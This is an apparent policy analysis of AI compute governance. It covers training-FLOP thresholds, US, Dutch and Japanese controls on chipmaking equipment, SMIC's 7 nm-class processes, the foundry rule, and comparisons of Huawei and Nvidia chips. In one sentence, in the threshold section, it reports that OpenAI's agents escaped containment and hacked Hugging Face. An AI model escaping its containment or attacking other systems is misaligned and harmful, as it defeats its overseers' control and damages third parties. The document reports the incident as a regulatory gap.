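Some proposals for international treaties set a lower limit for post-training than for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One of them would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The limits on total training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

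### Thresholds as a first filter

The best argument for a training threshold is that a developer can calculate, before training starts, how much computation a model will use. The developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of training data before booking the chips, but no one can test the model's capabilities until it exists. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, and the cost of training keeps small developers below the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. In the EU, the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

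A filter of this kind can be wrong about some models, but it has to keep up with the field, and the existing laws do this badly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training computation for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold that at first covers only the leading models soon covers many others. In 2025, Erben and colleagues already thought the EU threshold covered too many models and recommended raising it to 10²⁶, with reviews twice a year.

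As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation each year. A regulator that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability should therefore lower its compute threshold over time, while one that wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise it.

That disagreement was behind a US dispute in late 2026 over a draft federal bill, written by the AI company Anthropic, that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later argued that the threshold could favour the best-funded laboratories by imposing costs on smaller ones, and said it was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷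 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

At DeepSeek's efficiency and $2 per chip hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million, which many startups could afford, while 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. But models that cost less to train can still be dangerous. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

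Existing regimes are also hard to enforce. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none has an independent technical way to confirm a reported total or find an undeclared run. Developers can also keep the official count low by building on smaller or existing models, which can be a legitimate way to save money but also a way to avoid regulation.

A developer that crosses the threshold comes under the law, but its duties under that law may not cover what goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity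 incidents*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring all of a company's computation instead of one model's at a time. Each company would log all its chip hours and label them by purpose, such as research or serving customers. The accounts would include experiments, failed runs and inference, so nobody would have to decide which of them belonged to a particular model. Disputes would instead be about the labels, because a company under pressure to slow down would have an incentive to label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be reliable under that pressure, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

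## Process nodes and chipmaking equipment

Controls on finished chips matter less to a country that can make its own. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Those rules use different measures, including nanometres, layer counts and how accurately a machine lines up one pattern on top of another.

### How a factory makes a layer

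A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them. It repeats four basic steps for each layer:

1. Deposition: a machine coats the wafer with a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal.
2. Patterning: the fab covers the film with a light-sensitive coating called resist. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, and a chemical developer washes part of it away.
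3. Etching: a gas or liquid removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it.
4. Inspection: measuring tools look for defects and check the width of the lines and their alignment with the layer below.

The Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by China's leading foundry, SMIC, has 14 layers of wiring alone, according to a teardown in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). A mistake in any layer can ruin the die, so small error rates compound. If each step in a 1,000-step process leaves 99.9 per cent of dies intact, about 37 per cent survive the whole process. With 1,200 steps, about 30 per cent do.

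### What "7 nm" means

Node names once roughly matched a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate, but they stopped doing so decades ago. "7 nm" is now a label for a generation of technology, and each company chooses its own labels.

Engineers who take chips apart instead measure pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030, made with SMIC's N+3 (its third 7 nm-class process), with a cheap phone chip made with TSMC's N6 (an improved version of its 7 nm process).

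| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of logic | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the finest wiring | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistor density, millions per square millimetre | 113.4 | 107.7 |

None of these dimensions is close to 7 nm. Multiplying the first two rows, gate pitch and cell height, gives an area 5 per cent smaller for N+3, so its density is 5 per cent higher.

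Transistor density is a better guide to a process than its node name, but the density given for a process describes tightly packed logic, not a whole chip. TSMC's 5 nm-class processes can reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100, which is made on one of them, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre.

Comparing a single pitch can be more misleading. The finest wiring in SMIC's N+3 process has a tighter pitch than the 36 nm wiring in Intel's latest laptop processors, which use the far more advanced 18A process. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that this doesn't make SMIC's process competitive with Intel's. Intel can use looser wiring on the front of the wafer because it moved the power wiring to the back. N+3's density is still 38 per cent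 below that of Intel's densest 18A cells.

A newer node also speeds up AI work by less than it increases density. *Defying Moore* models the same kind of chip at 12 nm and at 3 nm, both with a die of about 800 square millimetres. The 3 nm process fits about seven times as much logic into the same area, but typical AI workloads run at most 2.9 times as fast, partly because memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the logic process. Going from 7 nm to 3 nm makes them at most 1.45 times as fast. In tests on Nvidia's V100 and A100, the model slightly overestimated the gain on most workloads, so the true benefit may be smaller. However, the model holds memory bandwidth fixed, whereas companies usually upgrade the memory too when they move to a newer process.

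### The resolution formula

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

Half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and the resist. For closely spaced lines, k1 cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

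Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, with mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

| Machine | Wavelength ÷ numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.28 | Pitch at k1 = 0.28 |
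|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 ÷ 1.35 | 36 nm | 40 nm | 80 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 ÷ 0.33 | 10 nm | 11 nm | 23 nm |
| Newest EUV | 13.5 ÷ 0.55 | 6 nm | 7 nm | 14 nm |

A k1 of 0.28 is realistic for an immersion machine. Several of the Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, and Ahmad and Wagner note that chipmakers design such layers at the limit of what a single DUV exposure can print. EUV users generally stay further from the limit, because random variations in the light and the resist cause more defects at the finest pitches.

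Export rules sometimes use the same formula with a fixed k1 to define a machine's "minimum resolvable feature". Choosing a k1 of 0.35 instead of 0.25 raises an immersion machine's figure from 36 nm to 50 nm.

### Finer lines from older machines

The formula's limit applies to a single exposure, but a fab can combine several steps to make finer lines. In self-aligned double patterning, it first prints temporary lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm. It coats them with a thin film and etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the two sides of each line. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving twice as many lines of film at a pitch of 40 nm. Repeating the process, called quadruple patterning, gives four times as many lines as the first print. Further masks cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

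| Part of the Kirin 9030 | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning from lines 128 nm apart |
| Finest wiring (M0) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next two layers (M1 and M2) | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Middle layers (M4 to M6) | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |

Ahmad and Wagner inferred these methods from the shapes and spacing of the lines. The widths of the finest wires, for example, alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is typical of quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6 uses only double patterning or its equivalent in the layers they examined, so SMIC needed more steps to reach about the same density.

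The extra steps take time and equipment, and they also reduce accuracy. Overlay is the alignment between one printed pattern and another. Suppose a fab makes lines at a 40 nm pitch by a simpler method than self-aligned patterning, printing half of them in one exposure and the other half in the spaces between. The gaps should all be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 2.4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 22.4 and 17.6 nm, an error of 12 per cent. A 1.5 nm shift gives an error of 7.5 per cent. Self-aligned patterning avoids this problem, but the cutting masks and the connections between layers still have to be aligned accurately.

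This technique was well established before SMIC used it. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC and Intel both reached 7 nm-class production with DUV machines.

### Which fabs count as advanced

Many equipment controls depend on what a fab makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) introduced the term "advanced-node integrated circuits" for chips that meet any of these tests:

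- logic chips that have non-planar transistors or come from a 16/14 nm process or below
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less

The logic test includes the shape of the transistor because node names are imprecise. Intel's 22 nm process used fins, so its chips count as advanced, while a planar chip with the same label does not. The 12 nm process that *Defying Moore* presents as a more accessible alternative to the newest nodes also uses non-planar transistors. A specialised 12 nm design might perform well, as the article argues, but a Chinese fab that made it would still count as advanced under US rules.

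NAND needs a separate test because its makers increase capacity by stacking memory cells vertically, so the number of layers is a better measure of how advanced a chip is than the width of its lines. Etching narrow, very deep holes through the whole stack is one of the harder manufacturing steps.

The DRAM test was harder to apply because memory makers use labels such as 1x, 1y, 1z and 1a for successive generations without giving an exact half-pitch. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the half-pitch test with measures of memory cell area and data stored per square millimetre. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs sees the refined criteria as a way to prevent loopholes.

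Outsiders can check storage density more easily than half-pitch, because they need only the chip's capacity and area. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, in some Kirin 9030 packages. They inferred from X-ray scans that the dies were consistent with a density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre (a gibibit is slightly more than a gigabit), which they consider roughly equal to other makers' 1z generation.

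### The overlay limits

Overlay can distinguish newer immersion machines from older ones when the resolution formula cannot, because the machines use the same light and their best lenses have the same numerical aperture. Overlay also matters directly for repeated patterning, and manufacturers publish it for each model, so officials can apply a limit without testing a machine.

In October 2023, BIS adopted two limits on "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine aligns two patterns when it prints both with the wafer on the same holder. Patel and colleagues say BIS took the criterion from Dutch controls, which used only the tighter limit.

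| Dedicated chuck overlay | ASML machines | Position under the October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Needed a Dutch licence for China |
| More than 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1980i series | Outside Dutch control; needed a US licence for an advanced fab in China |
| More than 2.40 nm | Older immersion machines | Outside both overlay limits |

The US limit applies to dedicated chuck overlay, which ASML's specifications for the NXT:1980Di give as about 1.6 nm. The specifications also give about 2.5 nm for matched-machine overlay, which applies when two machines print the two patterns. Using the matched-machine figure by mistake would put the NXT:1980Di outside the US limit.

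Washington used the American parts in some Dutch machines as grounds to control exports that the Netherlands did not restrict. US rules normally cover a foreign-made product going to China only if more than 25 per cent of its value is American. For machines between the two overlay limits, BIS lowered that threshold to zero, so any American content was enough. Patel and colleagues thought ASML would need many years to redesign the 1980i without US technology. Whether ASML could do so mattered less after September 2024, when the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for the 1970i and 1980i.

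The wider limit initially had little effect on sales because it covered only advanced fabs. ASML expected the new rules to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its shipments to China. China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's revenue that quarter, so the affected shipments made up about 5 to 7 per cent of total revenue.

Patel and colleagues considered the restriction far too lenient because SMIC could still buy the 1980i for any site except the two fabs that made its 7 nm chips. They expected motivated buyers to move machines between sites. A fab could also order equipment for older chips and later use it to make advanced ones.

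A commenter had already raised a similar objection with BIS, warning that Chinese foundries might resell entire production lines to military manufacturers. BIS replied that such transfers already needed authorisation and that suppliers usually had staff on site who helped run the machines. A lithography machine is harder to move unnoticed than a box of chips. But on-site staff cannot stop a fab from changing what it makes, and BIS's argument weakens as Chinese engineers take over more of the maintenance.

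### Etching, deposition and measurement

Repeated patterning depends as much on depositing and etching thin films as on the lithography machine, so controlling lithography alone would leave much of the process uncontrolled. In 2022, BIS put many of the tools used in this process in a new entry, 3B090. In 2023, it moved them to two existing entries, 3B001 for manufacturing equipment and 3B002 for test and inspection equipment, and added more types of tools.

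Export controls on etching equipment depend partly on the direction of the etch. Anisotropic etching cuts mainly in one direction, usually straight down, while isotropic etching removes material in all directions and can reach under other material. The 2022 rule covered only anisotropic dry etching, which uses a plasma. The 2023 rule added isotropic etching. *Wafer Wars*, Patel and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 rule, wrongly describes anisotropic etching as sideways and isotropic etching as vertical.

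Gate-all-around transistors, which have followed fin transistors at the leading edge, require etching that can reach underneath other material. A fab builds alternating sheets of silicon and silicon-germanium, then dissolves the silicon-germanium so that the gate can surround each silicon sheet. The 2023 rule covers liquid etching tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. This limit is well aimed because the process fails if the etch also removes the silicon sheets.

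The deposition limits were less effective at separating advanced tools from ordinary ones. One 2022 parameter covered machines that deposit cobalt or tungsten with no gap larger than 3 nm in the metal. A commenter told BIS that fabs had deposited tungsten this way for more than two decades, including for 90 nm chips, and called the reference to tungsten an apparent mistake. Another commenter pointed out that the controls were too narrow in one respect, because they covered electroplating of cobalt but not "electroless" plating, which does the same job without an electric current. BIS agreed and added it.

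### Parts, servicing and listed companies

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, so a government can also restrict support for machines a fab already owns. Exporters need a US licence to send almost any item under US jurisdiction, including spare parts, to a fab in China that they know makes advanced-node chips. The 2022 rule also restricted Americans' support for such fabs, even if no American product was involved.

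In 2023, BIS loosened its restriction on U.S. persons so that they could keep working for companies based in closely allied countries. One commenter had pointed out that no ally similarly restricted its own citizens. The control therefore did not cover a Dutch engineer servicing a Dutch machine.

Patel and colleagues predicted in October 2023 that China would be able to service its DUV machines within two years. According to 3DTested, SMIC developed N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022, along with some Chinese tools. The restrictions have not stopped SMIC from using those machines to develop new processes, whoever maintains them.

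The December 2024 rule extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. Squire Patton Boggs note that it also listed eight new "red flags" that exporters should investigate, and created a licence exception for limited shipments to less advanced fabs.

In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would affect equipment sales to subsidiaries of companies, such as SMIC, that are on US trade blacklists. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any firm it owns at least half of. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a supplier can still treat an unlisted subsidiary differently from its listed parent, unless another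 control applies.

### The Huawei phone of 2023

In August 2023, less than a year after the first equipment controls, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process. Many commentators took the phone as proof that US policy had failed. That September, SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work, published an article with "US Sanctions Have Failed" in its title.

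Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress the same month that officials had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips at scale. She and the critics were partly answering different questions, because a teardown of one phone shows that a fab can make a chip but reveals little about how many working chips it gets from each wafer.

The share of good dies, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger. A simple model assumes that defects land at random and that any defect ruins a die:

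Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The table applies it to a phone chip of 140 square millimetres, about the size of the Kirin 9030, and an AI chip the size of the H100. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 450 of the phone chips or 63 of the AI chips.

| Defects per square centimetre | Good phone chips per wafer | Good AI chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 390 (87%) | 28 (44%) |
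| 0.5 | 223 (50%) | 1 (2%) |

At the higher defect rate, a company could keep selling phone chips but would struggle to make large AI chips at all. Real chipmakers do better because they can switch off the damaged part of a die and still sell the chip, but large chips still have lower yields than small ones.

In *Wafer Wars*, Patel and colleagues argued that high-volume production was coming. They put SMIC's N+2 capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers a month, enough for "millions of accelerators at even 50% yields". At that yield, the capacity would indeed produce about 7.5 million good H100-sized chips a year if SMIC made nothing else. But 50 per cent is optimistic for a die that large. Without salvaging damaged dies, it requires fewer than 0.09 defects per square centimetre, a rate at which almost 90 per cent of phone chips would work. SMIC also uses this capacity to make phone chips, which leaves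 less for AI chips.

The timing also makes the phone a weaker test of the October 2022 rule. Months before the rule, SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC was shipping chips from its first 7 nm process. SMIC already had DUV immersion machines, which had been enough to make 7 nm chips elsewhere.

Whether the controls failed depends on their purpose. They could not realistically keep China from making logic chips below 14 nm while SMIC had those machines. They did much better at keeping Chinese chips behind the leading edge. In 2020, TSMC made Huawei's flagship phone chip on its 5 nm process. After the US cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company had to return to a 7 nm-class process in 2023, and SMIC's N+3 is still less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

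The critics' strongest argument was about the equipment that China kept buying. Lam Research, a major maker of etching tools, doubled its revenue from China in a single quarter of 2023, to $1.67 billion. CXMT alone planned to receive more than $7 billion of DRAM equipment, according to Patel and colleagues. Much of this equipment was for older chips, but a fab can use many of the same machines for advanced ones, so the purchases gave China more room to expand later.

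### What SMIC can make now

N+3 is the most advanced process that SMIC is known to use in a product on sale. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in a teardown of the Kirin 9030 and found it significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Its density is about 18 per cent lower than TSMC's first 5 nm process. Calling N+3 a 5 nm process, as some observers did before the teardown, is therefore misleading.

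The gap in energy efficiency is wider than the gap in density. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power phone cores did 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient. They attribute the difference to both SMIC's older process and Huawei's core designs, so the ratio overstates the gap caused by SMIC's process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also reports rising density and a large gap in efficiency.

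SMIC does not publish its N+3 yield. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring. The yield is hard to infer from SMIC's capacity use and revenue. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time. Those figures cover the whole company, which mostly makes older chips, and a fab can be fully occupied even if many of its dies don't work.

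James calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry, but it may not remain the only one. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, because the government told it to. Controls aimed at particular SMIC fabs would then miss some of China's advanced production.

SMIC could also increase transistor density further without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, level with TSMC's 5 nm process. That would probably require quadruple patterning in one or two more wiring layers. A later N+5, with some wiring on the back of the wafer, might reach 164 million. These projections are based on geometry and don't show that SMIC could make such chips at an acceptable cost. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be harder than N+3, with less room for error at each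 step.

### The foundry rule

A Chinese company doesn't need SMIC if it can get a foreign foundry to make its chips. Dies made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's AI processors in 2024, four years after Huawei was cut off from the foundry.

Because foundries could not reliably check customers' claims about a design, the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the starting assumption in January 2025. When a foundry makes a logic die at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the die is for a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. The rule originally gave it three ways to overcome the presumption:

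- The designer is on a US list of approved companies or qualifies as an authorised designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has few enough transistors.
- A packaging company approved by the United States confirms the same thing.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Its summary gives no figure for 2028, when the 35 billion limit presumably still applies.

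The foundry can estimate the number of transistors instead of counting them individually, by multiplying the density its process can reach by the area of each die and adding up the results. Thirty billion transistors correspond to 279 square millimetres of die area at N6's density, and to 217 at 138 million transistors per square millimetre. This estimate is usually higher than the real number because no chip packs its whole area that tightly.

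The transistor limit is not a control parameter, though it is easy to mistake for one. A low count removes the presumption, but a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds is still controlled. For example, a die of 217 square millimetres with the H100's performance density of 19.4 would have a TPP of about 4,200, which puts a data-centre chip in 3A090.a even though its transistor count is at the limit. The H20, by contrast, has 80 billion transistors but falls outside 3A090.

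In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the presumption harder to overcome for some designers, depending, according to Morrison Foerster, on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. 이 (2026) reports in South Korea's Electronic Times (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that the two routes based on transistor counts are now closed to designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern, and from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only the route for approved or authorised designers remains open to them.

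The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in South-East Asia to order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries while keeping each design just below the transistor limit. This also burdens legitimate small designers. A Singaporean company with a 10-billion-transistor car chip could previously rely on its packaging company's count. Now its foundry has to treat the chip as a controlled AI processor unless the US recognises the company as a designer. According to the same article, Samsung's foundry could lose business, as could South Korean packaging companies, which hold six of the 24 places on the approved list.

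The remaining route is also about to narrow. Designers that meet certain criteria have so far counted as authorised without applying for approval. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended that arrangement from 13 April to 31 December. After that, a designer must apply, and counts as authorised for only 180 days while it seeks approval, according to the law firm WSGR.

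## Comparing American and Chinese chips and output

Analysts often judge whether export controls are working by comparing Huawei's AI chips with Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that Huawei could not make up the difference by making more chips. Anyone with the chips' specifications can check most of the figures in this debate.

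### Five times as powerful, or three

McGuire's ratio compares TPP. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the B300, has a TPP of 56,000. Huawei's best was the Ascend 910C. A system of 384 of these chips performs about 300,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 781 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of 12,500. Cottier and Bye's conversion rate implies slightly lower figures, about 752 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 12,030. The ratio is therefore 4.5 to 4.7, which McGuire could fairly round to five.

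Part of the B300's TPP comes from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. The 910C has no 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point mode and has to run such work at 16 bits, so the gap between the two chips depends heavily on the number format.

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 910C | Ratio | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 56,000 | 12,500 | 4.5 | Where a chip falls under the US rules |
| 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | 2,250 | 781 | 2.9 | Training at 16 bits |
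| 8-bit floating-point speed | 4,500 | 781, at 16 bits | 5.8 | Training mostly at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | 14,000 | 781, at 16 bits | 18 | Serving 4-bit models in large batches |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 8,000 | 3,200 | 2.5 | Generating text in small batches |

McGuire writes in an appendix to his analysis that relying on TPP leaves out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and that including them would increase the American lead. The table supports this for work that developers can do in those formats. But the factor of five already includes some of the benefit, since it would be about three without the B300's 4-bit rate.

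### Six times the H20 and nine times the limit

McGuire also writes that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times the maximum that US thresholds permit. The first figure is right, since the H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The second implies a maximum TPP of about 1,760, but Nvidia could sell the H20, which exceeds that, to China without a licence until April 2025.

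The statement makes sense if "maximum" means a TPP of 1,600, since 3A090 doesn't cover chips below that level, whatever their performance density. The H200 has 9.9 times that TPP, and McGuire seems to have dropped the decimals from both ratios. The H20 is above 1,600 but stayed outside the entry because its large die lowers its performance density. For a data-centre chip with a die that size, the limit is just under 2,400, and the H200 has 6.6 times that.

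This is hard to work out from McGuire's description of the rules, which lists the two control parameters as TPP and memory bandwidth instead of TPP and performance density. Bandwidth affected the H20 only through the April 2025 letters from BIS.

### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

To make up for weaker chips, Huawei links more of them together. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs could beat Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the same generation as the B200 and B300.

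| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei's figure as a multiple of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| 16-bit speed per chip (trillions per second) | 781 | 2,500 | 0.31 |
| Memory capacity (terabytes) | 49 | about 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |

The claim holds for these totals, although Patel and colleagues somewhat overstate the 1.7-fold difference in computing speed when they call it "almost double". It fails for shorter floating-point formats, because the Nvidia rack reaches about 360 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 720 at 4 bits, while the Huawei system stays at 300.

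Huawei's CloudMatrix also draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack and uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Tom's Hardware puts the energy ratio at 2.3, which implies a slightly lower estimate of total power. The electricity needed for one CloudMatrix could run four of Nvidia's racks, which together provide 720 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits.

Patel and colleagues argue that the higher power use matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. That is a good defence of the power use but a weak defence of the overall design, which needs five times as many of the scarce chips. Huawei had little choice, because it could not buy or make a chip as fast as Nvidia's.

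Another drawback of the design is its networking, which requires 6,912 optical transceivers per system to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei got a similar idea to work at a larger scale, which is an engineering achievement.

Huawei's own paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), describes running DeepSeek's models on the system. Tom's Hardware quotes a Huawei scientist as saying the company published it to build confidence in Chinese-developed processors. The paper compares its results with those of Nvidia's H800 and H100, so it is weak evidence of how the system compares with the newer GB200.

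### What the 60 per cent figure measured

Many analyses cite a finding by DeepSeek that the 910C reaches 60 per cent of the H100's performance, but the public evidence for it is thin. Connatser quotes an X post in which Yuchen Jin put the chip's inference performance at 60 per cent of the H100's "from developers [sic] experience" and said hand-written code could raise it. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* credits the result to DeepSeek's research. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to an article on a WeChat account called AGIHunt and gives the figure as "up to" 60 per cent.

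None of these accounts specifies the model, batch size or number format, all of which affect the result. The 910C's 16-bit speed is 79 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed and 39 per cent of its 8-bit speed, while its memory bandwidth is 96 per cent of the H100's. A result of 60 per cent would therefore be disappointing if both chips were generating text in small batches at 16 bits, but impressive if the H100 was processing long prompts at 8 bits.

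The figure has also changed as writers repeated it. McGuire gives it in three forms: the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H100, the H100 is 60 per cent better than the 910C, and the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H200. The first would make the H100 67 per cent better than the 910C, not 60 per cent. The third is a different comparison, because the H200 has faster memory than the H100.

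The figure does not cover training, where Jin considered long-term reliability a critical weakness of Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 910Cs. Post-training is usually a smaller job than pre-training, so this does not show whether the chips can handle a full training run.

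### From a wafer to a finished chip

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because they count different things. Each 910C contains two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, and some packages fail during assembly:

Finished chips = packaging yield × the lesser of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the 910C and has 0.2 defects per square centimetre.

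1. Each die is about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 80.
2. About 26 per cent of them work, or 21 per wafer.
3. A year's 120,000 wafers yield about 2.5 million good dies, enough for nearly 1.3 million chips.
4. If 80 per cent of packages work, Huawei gets about a million finished chips, provided it has about 10 million HBM stacks.
5. With only 2 million stacks, it can assemble 250,000 packages and gets 200,000 working chips.

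In the last case, doubling the number of wafers would not increase chip output. The figure of 2 million stacks comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts that CXMT could make that many in 2026. It estimates that they would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which leaves no allowance for packaging losses.

Turning a new wafer into a packaged Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. A wafer that SMIC starts in June therefore counts towards the following year's chip output.

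The same arithmetic helps explain why Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the 910C. McGuire took the decline as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI puts the 950's speed at 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000 either way. It estimates that the chip's two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each.

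| At 0.2 defects per square centimetre | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 26% | 45% |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | about 11 | about 32 |
| TPP per chip | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| TPP per wafer | about 130,000 | about 260,000 |

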